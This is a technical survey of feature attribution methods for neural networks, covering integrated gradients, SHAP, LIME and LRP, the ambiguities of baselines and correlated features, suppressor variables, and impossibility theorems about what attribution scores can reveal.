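# Failures of feature attribution in deep learning, and whether they grow with model complexity

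## What feature attribution methods compute

Feature attribution methods explain the output of a machine learning model, usually a deep neural network, by scoring how much each feature of the input mattered. A feature can be a pixel in a photograph, a word in a review or a column in a table of patient records. A neural network is a function with many adjustable weights, arranged in layers, which a training procedure sets from examples. Nobody writes down its rules, and inspecting the weights seldom shows why the network labeled a particular photograph "wolf". Attribution methods are post hoc, meaning that people apply them after training to a model that wasn't designed to be interpretable.

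Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, illustrate the idea with a model that predicts flu. The attribution for one patient lists "sneeze" and "headache" as evidence for the prediction and "no fatigue" as evidence against it, each with a weight. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a formal definition. The model takes an input $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$ and outputs a single number $f(x)$, such as the score for the class "wolf". The baseline $x'$ is a reference input that stands for the features being absent. An attribution is a list $(\phi_1, \dots, \phi_d)$ in which $\phi_i$ is the contribution of feature $i$ to the output, relative to the baseline. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan argue that a baseline is needed because people assign blame by imagining the situation without the supposed cause. For images, they suggest a black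 picture as the baseline.

Developers use the scores mainly for debugging, especially for catching spurious cues, which are patterns that predict the right answer in the training data but not elsewhere. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to separate newsgroup messages about Christianity from messages about atheism, and it was 94% accurate on held-out messages. The attributions gave weight to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism. On web pages about the same two subjects, the classifier was only 57.3% accurate. A version trained without many of these words reached 69.0% on the web pages, although it did worse on the original test.

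They also deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. Of 27 graduate students who looked at ten of its predictions, 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. After seeing the attributions, 25 did, and the number who trusted the model fell from 10 to 3. The same students answered both times and there was no comparison group, so seeing the predictions a second time may account for part of the change.

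Other uses require more of the scores. A network that diagnoses from scans could show a doctor which part of the image led to its recommendation, and so justify it. Sundararajan and colleagues also applied their method to a chemistry network, and they suggest that developers could extract insights from a trained network and put them into a system of explicit rules. Using attribution for discovery in this way requires scores that describe the network correctly and a network that has learned something true about the world.

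### The main methods

The simplest score is a slope. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, start from a linear model, where the size of a weight shows how important its pixel is, and approximate the network near the given image by a linear function. The weights of that function are the partial derivatives of the output, which together make up the input gradient:

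$$\phi_i = \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

The score is the rate at which the output moves when feature $i$ changes by a tiny amount. Simonyan and colleagues display its absolute value as a picture, the saliency map. Gradient times input multiplies the slope by the feature's own value,

$$\phi_i = x_i \, \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i},$$

which amounts to treating the network as a linear model and reading off each feature's term, as *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (2023) describes it.

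SmoothGrad averages slopes over the neighbourhood of the input. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, add random noise to the image $n$ times and take the mean of the resulting gradients:

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{k=1}^{n} \frac{\partial f(x + \varepsilon_k)}{\partial x_i}, \qquad \varepsilon_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

They found that noise of 10 to 20% of the pixel range worked well, and that the pictures changed little beyond 50 samples. In their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) write the same formula with absolute values inside the average. This changes its meaning, because only the signed average estimates the exact gradient of a blurred copy of the model.

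Integrated gradients, the method of Sundararajan and colleagues, averages slopes along the straight line from the baseline to the input and multiplies by the distance that the feature travelled:

$$\phi_i = (x_i - x_i') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i} \, d\alpha$$

At each point on the line from $x'$ to $x$, the chain rule splits the rate of change of $f$ into one term per feature. Integrating each term along the line gives that feature's score, so the scores add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property called completeness. In practice, a sum over 20 to 300 points approximates the integral.

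A second group of methods takes features away and watches the output. Occlusion, which Zeiler and Fergus applied to photographs in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), covers part of the image. For a single feature the score is the drop in output when the baseline value replaces it and all else stays put:

$$\phi_i = f(x) - f(x \text{ with } x_i = x_i')$$

Shapley values repeat this comparison against every possible background. They come from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 for dividing a joint payoff among players. Let $v(S)$ be the model's output when it has only the features in the set $S$. Then

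$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!} \, \big[ v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S) \big]$$

The Shapley value of feature $i$ is the average change in the output when $i$ is added, taken over every possible order of adding the features one at a time. Occlusion measures only the change when $i$ is added last.

Most networks cannot run on part of an input, so attribution methods must choose a definition of $v(S)$. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which defines it as the expected output given the known features, $E[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S]$. Software often simplifies this by filling in the missing features with values from reference data, as if the features were independent. Lundberg and Lee prove that, once $v$ is defined, only Shapley values satisfy three conditions: the scores add up to the output minus its expected value,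 absent features get zero, and a feature's score never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much whichever other features are present. Exact calculation takes $2^d$ evaluations of $v$, which is impractical beyond about 20 features, so most implementations estimate the scores by sampling.

LIME, from Ribeiro and colleagues, fits a small linear model to the large one. It switches words or patches of the image off at random, runs the network on each altered copy $z$, and looks for the simple model $g$ that minimises

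$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z) \, \big( f(z) - g(z') \big)^2 + \Omega(g)$$

Here $z'$ is the list of ones and zeros recording which parts stayed on, $\pi_x(z)$ gives more weight to copies close to the original, and $\Omega$ penalises explanations with too many features. The coefficients of $g$ are the scores, and they describe a linear approximation of the network around one input. Lundberg and Lee's method, Kernel SHAP, chooses the weights so that this regression returns exact Shapley values when there is no penalty and all copies are included.

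The remaining methods need access to the network's layers. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the output and hands it back one layer at a time, each unit receiving a share in proportion to what it put in. If unit $i$ has activation $x_i$ and feeds unit $j$ through the weight $w_{ij}$, and $z_j$ is the total input to $j$, a common rule is

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{x_i w_{ij}}{z_j + \epsilon \, \mathrm{sign}(z_j)} \, R_j$$

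with a small $\epsilon$ to avoid division by zero. The shares $R_i$ that reach the input are the scores. DeepLIFT does the same bookkeeping on differences from a baseline, replacing $x_i$ and $z_j$ by $x_i - x_i'$ and $z_j - z_j'$.

Guided backpropagation alters the gradient calculation at the network's ReLUs, units that pass a positive number on unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. An ordinary gradient travels back through a ReLU only where the unit's input $u$ was positive. Guided backpropagation also discards any backward signal $r$ that is itself negative:

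$$r_{\text{new}} = r \cdot \mathbf{1}[u > 0] \cdot \mathbf{1}[r > 0]$$

The result is a gradient-like picture that favours positive contributions to the class score.

Grad-CAM stops short of the pixels. Selvaraju, Das and colleagues designed it in *Grad-CAM* (2016) for convolutional networks, whose layers scan an image for patterns and produce a grid $A^k$ of responses for each pattern $k$. It works on the last such layer:

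$$L = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big( \sum_k \alpha_k A^k \Big), \qquad \alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial f}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

where $Z$ is the number of grid positions. The map $L$ shows where in the image the patterns that raise the class score turned up. It is coarse, and software stretches it to the size of the photograph.

### A linear model worked by hand

The model $f = 3a + 2b$ outputs 7 at the input $a = 1$, $b = 2$ and 0 at the baseline $a = b = 0$.

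| Method | Working for $a$ | Working for $b$ | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | slope 3 | slope 2 | 3 and 2 |
| SmoothGrad | slope 3 at every noisy copy | slope 2 at every noisy copy | 3 and 2 |
| Gradient times input | 1 × 3 | 2 × 2 | 3 and 4 |
| Integrated gradients | (1 − 0) × average slope 3 | (2 − 0) × average slope 2 | 3 and 4 |
| Occlusion | 7 − 4 | 7 − 3 | 3 and 4 |
| Shapley values | 3 if $a$ arrives first, 3 if second | 4 if $b$ arrives first, 4 if second | 3 and 4 |
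| LIME, without penalty | coefficient that fits the outputs 0, 3, 4 and 7 | the same fit | 3 and 4 |
| LRP | 3/7 of 7 | 4/7 of 7 | 3 and 4 |

Guided backpropagation falls back on the plain gradient here, for want of ReLUs, and Grad-CAM has no convolutional layer to work on.

The six procedures measure different things, and they all give 3 and 4 here only because the model is so simple. If $3a$ is replaced by $3a^2$, the output at $a = 1$ is still 7, but gradient times input now gives $a$ a score of 6, while integrated gradients, occlusion and Shapley values still give it 3. Those three no longer all agree once the features interact, meaning that the effect of one depends on the value of another.

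In *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) require that the scores of any group of features add up to the change in output when the whole group is set to zero. Gradient times input, integrated gradients, LRP, DeepLIFT and occlusion all meet this requirement for groups of every size only if the model is linear or behaves linearly on the task, and in that case the five methods give the same scores. *Interpreting Interpretations* (2020) proves that SmoothGrad also equals the plain gradient on a linear model. A real network can be close to linear. On film reviews, Ancona and colleagues found that the five methods gave equivalent results for a very shallow network, in which each word apparently contributed regardless of its context.

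### Terms for judging an attribution

Completeness is easy to check by adding up the scores. Scores of 3 and 4 satisfy it because they sum to 7, but the gradient's 3 and 2 sum to only 5. Completeness fixes only the total, so scores of 7 and 0 would also satisfy it.

Faithfulness is how well an explanation matches what the model computes, and plausibility is how well it matches what people think the reasons are or should be. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) illustrates the difference with a text generator trained on human-written explanations, whose output may convince readers but isn't guaranteed to describe the model's reasoning. A recent survey, *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), makes the same distinction. Researchers often measure plausibility by comparing an explanation with the words that human annotators highlighted, as *Aligning Faithful Interpretations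 with their Social Attribution* (2020) notes. Plausibility matters little for debugging. When a classifier labels an animal a wolf because of snow in the image, an attribution that highlights the snow is useful because it shows what the classifier relied on, even though snow is a bad reason for the label.

Stability is how little an explanation changes under a change that should not matter, such as faint noise in a photograph, different random samples in a method like LIME, or a different training run of the network. For changes to the input, Sarpong and Commey give a strict version, which requires the scores $\phi$ to change by at most some constant $L$ times the change in the input, for every pair of inputs: $\lVert \phi(x_1) - \phi(x_2) \rVert \le L \, \lVert x_1 - x_2 \rVert$.

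### Ambiguity, shortcoming and error

Complaints about attribution methods tend to conflate three problems that need different remedies. One is ambiguity, where a question has several answers. Ancona and colleagues imagine a model of the capital that two investments will yield in ten years, $C = 1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2$, with 100,000 dollars in the first and 1,000 in the second. An investor deciding where to put the next dollar should compare the slopes, and the second investment has the higher one (10 against 1.05). But the first investment contributes more of the final 115,000 dollars (105,000 against 10,000), so it matters more to someone asking where that money came from. Both answers are correct, and the remedy is to state which question is being asked. The choice of baseline creates the same kind of ambiguity.

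An attribution has a shortcoming when it is true but leaves out something the user needed. Suppose a model raises a patient's risk only when age and blood pressure are both high. Equal scores for the two may divide the credit fairly, but the doctor cannot learn from them that treating the blood pressure would remove the whole increase. Computing the scores more accurately would not help, because a list with one number per feature cannot show that the increase requires both.

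An error is a false answer, such as a high score offered as evidence that the model used a column it never reads. Whether a score is false depends on what it is meant to measure. For example, the gradient of 2 for feature $b$ is correct as a slope but wrong as a share of the output.

Researchers look for these faults in several ways. Some work through functions of two inputs by hand or prove limits that hold for classes of methods. Others randomize a trained network's weights, construct data for which the correct attribution is known, remove the highest-scoring features, or change the input slightly and check whether the scores change. Some compare scores across methods and retrained models, or observe how people, including doctors, use them. Fewer studies examine whether the faults get worse as the model or its task becomes more complex.

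## Ambiguities visible in functions of two inputs

Some disagreements about importance have nothing to do with the obscurity of neural networks. They already appear in functions of two inputs, which anyone can work through by hand. Let $a$ and $b$ each be 0 or 1. OR outputs 1 when at least one of them is 1, and AND outputs 1 only when both are. Formulas that also have slopes between 0 and 1 are

$$f_{\text{OR}} = a + b - ab, \qquad f_{\text{AND}} = ab$$

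At the input (1, 1) both functions output 1, and at the baseline (0, 0) both output 0. Shapley values average each input's contribution over the two orders in which the inputs can be added. Under OR, the first input added raises the output from 0 to 1 and the second changes nothing. Under AND, the first changes nothing and the second raises the output to 1. Each input therefore contributes 1 in one order and 0 in the other, so its score is one half under both functions. Integrated gradients give the same result. On the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) both inputs equal $\alpha$, so the slope with respect to $a$ is $1 - \alpha$ for OR and $\alpha$ for AND, and both average one half.

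| Method | Scores for OR | Scores for AND |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1/2 and 1/2 |
| Integrated gradients | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1/2 and 1/2 |
| LIME, equal weights and no penalty | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1/2 and 1/2 |
| Gradient | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| Occlusion | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 |

The patient whose risk rose only when age and blood pressure were both high was an example of AND. Under OR, treating the blood pressure would not lower the risk, but the doctor would see the same scores of one half for each factor. The function $(a + b)/2$ also gets these scores, and under it treating the blood pressure would halve the risk. In LIME, the fitted linear models for OR and AND differ only in the constant term (1/4 for OR and −1/4 for AND), which isn't one of the scores.

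The gradient and occlusion do distinguish OR from AND, giving each input a score of 0 for OR and 1 for AND. The zeros for OR correctly show that changing one input alone has no effect, but a model that ignored both inputs and always output 1 would get the same scores. The scores for AND correctly show that each input is necessary, but they add up to 2 when the output is only 1.

### Sufficient subsets instead of scores

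Another way to explain a prediction is to name a set of features that is enough to produce it. *The Struggles and Subjectivity of Feature-Based Explanations* (Camburu, Giunchiglia and colleagues, 2020) defines a minimal sufficient subset as a set of features that gives the same or almost the same prediction on its own and contains no smaller set that does. For AND, the only such subset is {a, b}. OR has two, {a} and {b}, and both are correct. These subsets therefore distinguish AND from OR, which Shapley values do not, provided the user sees all of them. Many programs return only one, and someone who sees just {a} for OR may conclude that b is irrelevant.

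Camburu and colleagues show the same conflict in an invented model that rates film reviews. It returns 0.9 if the review contains "very good", otherwise 0.7 for "nice", otherwise 0.6 for "good", and otherwise 0. A review with both "nice" and "very good" gets 0.9, and the minimal sufficient subset is {"very", "good"}. The Shapley values are 0.42 for "good", 0.37 for "nice" and 0.12 for "very". "Nice" gets about three times the weight of "very", even though it is not part of the rule that produced the score, because the Shapley average includes all the shortened reviews, and the model uses "nice" to score those without "good". *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020), a longer treatment of the argument, calls the subset a pointwise explanation, because it concerns this review alone, and calls the Shapley values a neighbourhood explanation.

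Neither kind of explanation is always more informative. A second invented model adds up scores for the appearance, smell and taste of a beer. One review praises an amazing appearance (worth 1) and a good smell (0.6) but complains of a bad taste (−0.6), so its total is 1. The minimal sufficient subset is {"amazing", "appearance"}, so the user doesn't learn that smell and taste cancelled out. The Shapley values include the other words, but "smell" gets 0.15 and "taste" gets 0.03, even though the model treats the three aspects alike.

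Removing words can also change how the model processes the remaining words. A third model rates only the smell, and assigns each adjective to the nearest aspect. Given "Tastes horrible, peculiar smell", it returns −0.3 because of "peculiar". But the Shapley value of "Tastes" is twice the size of that of "peculiar", because without "Tastes" the model attaches "horrible" to the smell. Camburu and colleagues suggest showing users both kinds of explanation. They wrote their models by hand as sets of rules, so the examples prove that the two kinds can conflict but don't show how often they do in trained networks.

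People's intuitions have not settled which kind is right. Lundberg and Lee asked participants to divide a payment among three people who scored 5, 4 and 0, where the payment depended on the highest score. Everyone chose 3, 2 and 0, which are the Shapley values. Camburu and colleagues object that Lundberg and Lee report neither the number of participants nor the instructions given to them. The task was also to divide money fairly, and someone asked instead which score determined the payment could reasonably name only the 5.

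Shapley values and integrated gradients can conflict with each other too, even with the same baseline. For the smaller of two numbers, $\min(x_1, x_2)$, at (1, 3) with a zero baseline, integrated gradients give everything to $x_1$, because it is the smaller one all along the line. The Shapley values are one half each, because neither input can raise the minimum alone. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, discuss the same function at (5, 1) and find neither interpretation obviously superior. (The Shapley scores that they print, 2.5 and −1.5, don't follow from a zero baseline, which again gives one half each.)

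For $(x_1 + x_2)^3$ at (5, 1), they get scores of 180 and 36 from integrated gradients but 170 and 46 from Shapley values. They also show that, apart from some technicalities, each method is the only one that satisfies a particular list of conditions, and the two lists differ in one condition. Integrated gradients satisfy proportionality, which means that if the model depends only on the sum of its inputs and the baseline is zero, the scores are proportional to the inputs, here 5 to 1. Shapley values instead satisfy demand monotonicity, which means that if raising a feature never lowers the output, it never lowers that feature's score either. Both conditions sound reasonable, but choosing either method means giving up one of them.

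### The choice of baseline

The baseline (0, 0) was also a choice. If AND at (1, 1) is compared with (1, 0), only $b$ has changed, so $b$ gets a score of 1 and $a$ gets 0. With the baseline (0, 1), the scores are reversed. Shapley values and integrated gradients both give these results. Sarpong and Commey use the AND function to show that two attributions can differ without either being wrong, because they are based on different comparisons.

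Even the sign of a score can depend on the baseline. In the model $f = 3a + 2b$ from the previous section, the input $a = 1$ scores 3 against a baseline of 0 and −3 against a baseline of 2. A feature that equals its baseline value scores 0 however much the model relies on it. If the baseline is a black image, integrated gradients give every black pixel a score of 0, including the pixels of a black animal that the network recognises by its colour.

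This flexibility is sometimes useful. Sundararajan and Najmi consider an applicant who was refused a loan. A baseline with the applicant's own age, but different values for things the applicant could change, keeps age out of the explanation. But someone must choose the baseline, and anyone who reads the scores must understand that choice.

Averaging over many baselines avoids singling one out. If the four combinations of 0 and 1 are equally likely as baselines, the averaged Shapley values are 3/8 for each input of AND and 1/8 for each input of OR. These scores distinguish the functions, but they divide a different total, the gap between the output and its average, which is 3/4 for AND and 1/4 for OR. The scores would also change if ones were rarer than zeros in the reference data.

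### Saturation

Take a model with a single input that rises and then levels off:

$$f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$$

The output equals $x$ below $x = 1$ and stays at 1 from there on. At $x = 2$ the gradient is 0. Integrated gradients from a baseline of 0 average a slope of 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second, then multiply by the distance 2, which gives 1. Both values are correct, because a slightly larger or smaller $x$ would not change the output, but setting $x$ to 0 would reduce it to 0.

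The same problem arises when the function is only nearly flat. Sarpong and Commey use $1 - e^{-5x}$, which rises by 0.993 between 0 and 1 but has a slope of only 0.034 at $x = 1$. Adding a little noise doesn't help much either. In the ReLU example, SmoothGrad with a standard deviation of 0.2 samples almost entirely between 1.4 and 2.6, where every slope is 0.

Occlusion gives the correct total here, because replacing $x$ by 0 takes the output from 1 to 0. It fails when two inputs saturate the output together, as in OR at (1, 1). Removing either input alone leaves the output at 1, and occlusion never removes both.

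### A feature that copies another

So far the inputs could vary freely. In real data they are often correlated, and then people disagree about what "removing a feature" means. Suppose the model is $f = a$, so its output does not depend on $b$, but in the data $b$ always equals $a$, and half the time both are 1.

Marginal (or interventional) removal, a shortcut that SHAP software often uses, fills in missing features as if they were independent of the known ones. At (1, 1), the average output is 1/2 before any feature is known. Learning that $a = 1$ raises it to 1, and learning $b$ never changes it, so the Shapley values are 1/2 for $a$ and 0 for $b$. Conditional (or observational) removal follows SHAP's original definition and uses only the cases that match the known features. Under this method, learning that $b = 1$ reveals that $a = 1$, which raises the expected output to 1. Whichever feature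 comes first contributes 1/2 and the second contributes nothing, so both Shapley values are 1/4.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, use this example to argue for marginal removal. They treat a program's inputs as the causes of its output, however the real quantities that the inputs record are related. To find an input's effect, one sets its value directly and leaves the other inputs distributed as usual, which is what marginal removal does. In their view, marginal removal was the right method for the SHAP software, and Lundberg and Lee were wrong to present it as an approximation to conditional removal.

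Their experiments add little to this argument. They compared both kinds of Shapley value with the "true" contributions of features in linear models, and the marginal kind came closer. But they defined a feature's true contribution as its weight times its distance from the mean, which is exactly its marginal Shapley value in a linear model.

Sundararajan and Najmi raise further objections to conditional removal. They fitted a linear model that used three of ten features to data from 442 diabetes patients, and the conditional values also gave credit to the seven unused features. Precise measurements cause a second problem. If no two patients share a value, any single feature identifies the patient, so whichever feature comes first gets all the credit and every feature ends up with the same score. Adding a tiny amount of noise to the diabetes data causes this, unless the software counts nearby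 values as matches, and nobody knows how near they should be.

They also show that a feature's conditional score can fall even when raising the feature raises the output. Take $f = 100x + y$ on data where (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1) are equally common. With $x = 1$, raising $y$ from 0 to 1 raises the output from 100 to 101, but the score of $y$ drops from about 16 to about −8. The score is negative because $y = 1$ makes $x = 0$ more likely.

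The main argument against marginal removal is that it runs the model on impossible inputs, such as $a = 0$, $b = 1$ in the copied-feature example. The functions $a$, $b$ and $ab$ give identical outputs on all possible data, so training could produce any of them. At $a = b = 1$, the marginal Shapley values of the two features are (1/2, 0) for $a$, (0, 1/2) for $b$ and (1/4, 1/4) for $ab$. These differ only because the functions behave differently on impossible inputs. Conditional Shapley values depend only on behaviour on possible data, so they are (1/4, 1/4) for all three functions and cannot show which column the model reads.

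*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) argues that the choice depends on the purpose. Marginal values are "true to the model", and Chen and colleagues prefer them for most explanations. In one example, a model of loan defaults, they ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value and set up to ten of them to the average, one at a time. The predicted risk fell much faster with the marginal ranking. They note that this is expected for a linear model, where the marginal ranking puts first the feature whose replacement changes the output most.

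Conditional values are "true to the data" and may suit a researcher who wants to learn about nature rather than one particular model. Chen and colleagues took the activity of 1,000 genes in leukemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They fitted a lasso model, which tends to give weight to one gene in a correlated group and none to the rest. Ranking genes by conditional values recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by marginal values, because the conditional values also gave credit to genes the lasso had left out. A researcher could instead keep the marginal values and switch to an elastic net, a model that spreads its weights over correlated genes. In Chen and colleagues' comparison, this also spread the credit.

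The two sides can draw opposite conclusions from the same score. Chen and colleagues predicted mortality for 25,535 people with a linear model that did not include body mass index. The marginal score for body mass index was 0, but the conditional score was not, because body mass index is correlated with features that the model did use, such as waist circumference. If the omitted feature were race, Sundararajan and Najmi would call a nonzero conditional score misleading, since it suggests that the model is sensitive to a feature it does not use. Chen and colleagues think that the score could reveal that a model relies on race indirectly.

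*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) finds serious problems with both ways of removing a feature. Conditional removal requires an additional model of how the features are related, and marginal removal evaluates the original model on inputs outside its data. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) offers a compromise that splits the score into a part due to the model and a part due to the dependence between features. There is still no consensus. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) calls the conditional version standard, whereas Sarpong and Commey recommend the marginal version as the default for tree-based models of tabular data. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still describes the choice as controversial.

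### A feature that cancels noise

In the copied-feature example, the disputed feature carried information about the target but the model ignored it. The reverse can also happen. Suppose that a model should recover a signal from two measurements:

$$x_1 = \text{signal} + \text{noise}, \qquad x_2 = \text{noise}$$

where signal and noise are independent. The model $f = x_1 - x_2$ is exactly right. It has to give $x_2$ a weight of −1, although $x_2$ on its own says nothing about the signal. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable. If noise reaches $x_1$ ten times as strongly, the right model is $x_1 - 10x_2$, and the uninformative feature has ten times the weight of the informative one.

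With a signal of 1 and a noise of 3, the inputs are 4 and 3 and the output is 1. Gradient times input, integrated gradients, occlusion and Shapley values with a zero baseline all give 4 to $x_1$ and −3 to $x_2$. If the noise were 0, they would give 1 and 0 for the same output. Conditional removal doesn't fix this. If signal and noise are both normally distributed around 0 with equal variance, the conditional Shapley values are 1.5 and −0.5. The suppressor still gets a score because knowing $x_2$ as well as $x_1$ allows a better guess at the signal.

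Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) give a medical example in *Explainable AI needs formal notions of explanation correctness*. A disease may depend on blood pressure but not on age, while normal blood pressure rises with age. A good model then uses age to correct the blood pressure reading. A high score for age would mislead a doctor who takes it to mean that age affects the disease, or a scientist looking for new risk factors. Lighting and weather can likewise be suppressors in photographs. They cite proofs that gradients, LRP, LIME, integrated gradients and Shapley values can all assign importance to suppressors, and benchmarks with known answers confirm this. Using a simpler model would not prevent the problem, since the model here is already linear.

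Whether such a score is an error depends on what someone concludes from it. The formula depends on $x_2$, so a clerk who mistypes $x_2$ will change the output. But in the real world, more noise would raise both measurements and leave the output unchanged. Janzing and colleagues deliberately consider only the inputs to the program, and in that sense $x_2$ matters. Haufe and colleagues want people to be able to learn about the disease from the model, and for that purpose a score on $x_2$ is misleading.

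### Two diagnoses

Haufe and colleagues conclude that attribution methods lack a defined notion of correctness. Ribeiro and colleagues, for example, never specified which features LIME should highlight, so in effect the algorithm became the definition of importance. Conditions such as "a feature the model ignores must score 0" are useful checks, but they don't establish that a score is correct or fit for a purpose. Haufe and colleagues want researchers to begin with what users need to know, turn that into a formal problem, and only then design a method and test it on data with known answers. They consider it premature to work on making explanations more stable or consistent before then.

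Haufe and colleagues suggest that, at a minimum, an important feature should be statistically associated with the target. This requirement rules out suppressors, but if it is applied to one feature at a time, it also rules out features that a model needs. Suppose the target is 1 when exactly one of two independent, fair coin flips comes up heads. Neither flip is associated with the target on its own, but no model can predict the target without both. The requirement is also wrong for a developer who wants to know which columns the model uses. Each kind of question would therefore need its own definition of correctness, and Haufe and colleagues accept this.

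Sarpong and Commey blame unstated choices. In their account, an attribution depends on up to five choices: how to represent missing features, the baseline, the path from baseline to input, the distribution of altered inputs, and the rule for passing scores back through the layers. Researchers can learn about the model from a disagreement between two methods only if the methods share these choices. Dependence on the baseline is a fault only when researchers leave the baseline unreported or present the result as the only correct one. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for publications, which covers these choices and other details such as the exact output explained, the random seeds, the results of validity tests and the known failure modes that apply.

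The checklist would clear up much of the confusion about baselines and copied features. A reader who knows that the scores 1/4 and 1/4 come from conditional removal will not take them as proof that the model reads both columns. The checklist helps less with suppressors, because recognising one requires knowing how the data arose, which a full description of the method doesn't supply. It doesn't help distinguish OR from AND, because the reports on both functions could correctly state the same method, baseline and way of removing features, and still give the same scores of one half and one half.

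## Proofs about what an attribution can tell its user

OR and AND get the same Shapley values at (1, 1), so the scores don't show which one a model computes. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024), in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, prove that with every complete and linear attribution method, users can likewise be unable to answer a wide range of questions about a model from the scores. If the baseline is a distribution, completeness means the scores add up to the output minus its average over that distribution. Linearity means that when one model is the sum of two others, its scores are the sums of theirs. Integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties.

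### A user's question as a hypothesis test

Suppose a bank's model has rejected a loan application, and the applicant wants to know whether a somewhat higher income would raise the score. This is a question about recourse. A developer might ask whether small changes in a feature that should be irrelevant affect the model's output at all. Both are yes-or-no questions about the model's behaviour near one input.

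The user sees the attribution $\phi(f)$ and applies some rule $h$, which gives the probability of answering yes. Let $H_1$ be the set of models for which yes is correct and $H_0$ the set for which no is correct. The rule has

$$\text{sensitivity} = \inf_{f \in H_1} h(\phi(f)), \qquad \text{specificity} = \inf_{f \in H_0} \big[ 1 - h(\phi(f)) \big]$$

Sensitivity is the probability of a correct yes and specificity the probability of a correct no, each for the least favourable model. Someone who ignores the attribution and says yes with probability $p$ has a sensitivity of $p$ and a specificity of $1 - p$. The theorem is that no rule based on a complete and linear attribution can beat this:

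$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

The result depends on two assumptions. First, the class of models must be rich enough to combine any of the behaviours in question near the input with a wide choice of behaviour farther away. Piecewise-linear functions, and therefore ReLU networks, meet this condition. Second, the baseline must lie at least partly outside the neighbourhood the question is about.

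### Two models with one attribution

A single feature is enough to see how the proof works. Let the baseline be 0 and the input 1, and compare

$$f(t) = t, \qquad g(t) = 2t - 4\,\mathrm{ReLU}(t - 0.75)$$

The function $g$ rises to 1.5 at $t = 0.75$ and then falls to 1 at $t = 1$. Both $f$ and $g$ are 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so by completeness both get a score of 1. But raising $t$ slightly above 1 raises $f$ and lowers $g$. A third function, which rises to 1 at $t = 0.75$ and stays there, also gets a score of 1, though small changes to $t$ around 1 don't affect it. The applicant and the developer therefore can't answer their questions from the score. Knowing the outputs at the baseline and the input wouldn't help, since they are the same for all three functions.

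With several features, one can add up functions like these, one per feature. SHAP and integrated gradients then score each feature as its function's value at the input minus that function's average over the baseline. One can make this difference any chosen number by changing the function only away from the input, so any list of scores is compatible with any local behaviour.

The inequality holds because the user answers yes with the same probability $q$ for two models that have the same attribution. If one model is in $H_0$ and the other is in $H_1$, sensitivity is at most $q$ and specificity is at most $1 - q$, so their sum is at most 1.

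The theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues is about what a user can infer from a method that is both complete and linear. Such methods exist, and SHAP is one. Later papers have paraphrased the result loosely. For example, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) write in *The Attribution Impossibility*, whose own theorem is about ranking correlated features, that Bilodeau and colleagues proved that completeness and linearity cannot coexist.

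Some axioms do conflict, but the conflicts involve other conditions. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) proves that no method can satisfy completeness, linearity, a "strong symmetry" condition, and the rule that a feature without any effect scores 0. It also proves that a complete method cannot give 0 to every feature that has no effect *near the input*. For example, the saturating function $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$ from the previous section is flat at $x = 2$, but completeness with a baseline of 0 requires a score of 1 there.

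### How much worse than the worst case is ordinary use?

The functions $f$ and $g$ were built to share a score, and one could suspect that such pairs are freaks. Bilodeau and colleagues answer this partly with a family of very simple models, $f(x) = ax^n - x$. They prove that, under conditions on the model and the baseline, the sign of the score gives the wrong direction at least a quarter of the time. (The proof needs a baseline with mean 0, a condition missing from the proposition.)

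When $a = 1$ and $n = 2$, with a baseline of 0, the score of $x$ is the output itself, $x^2 - x$, which is negative everywhere between 0 and 1. The slope is $2x - 1$, which is positive above one half. At $x = 0.75$ the score is about −0.19, even though increasing $x$ increases the output. If the inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the score has the wrong sign for half of them. Even a simple model can produce this error if its output curve turns between the baseline and the input.

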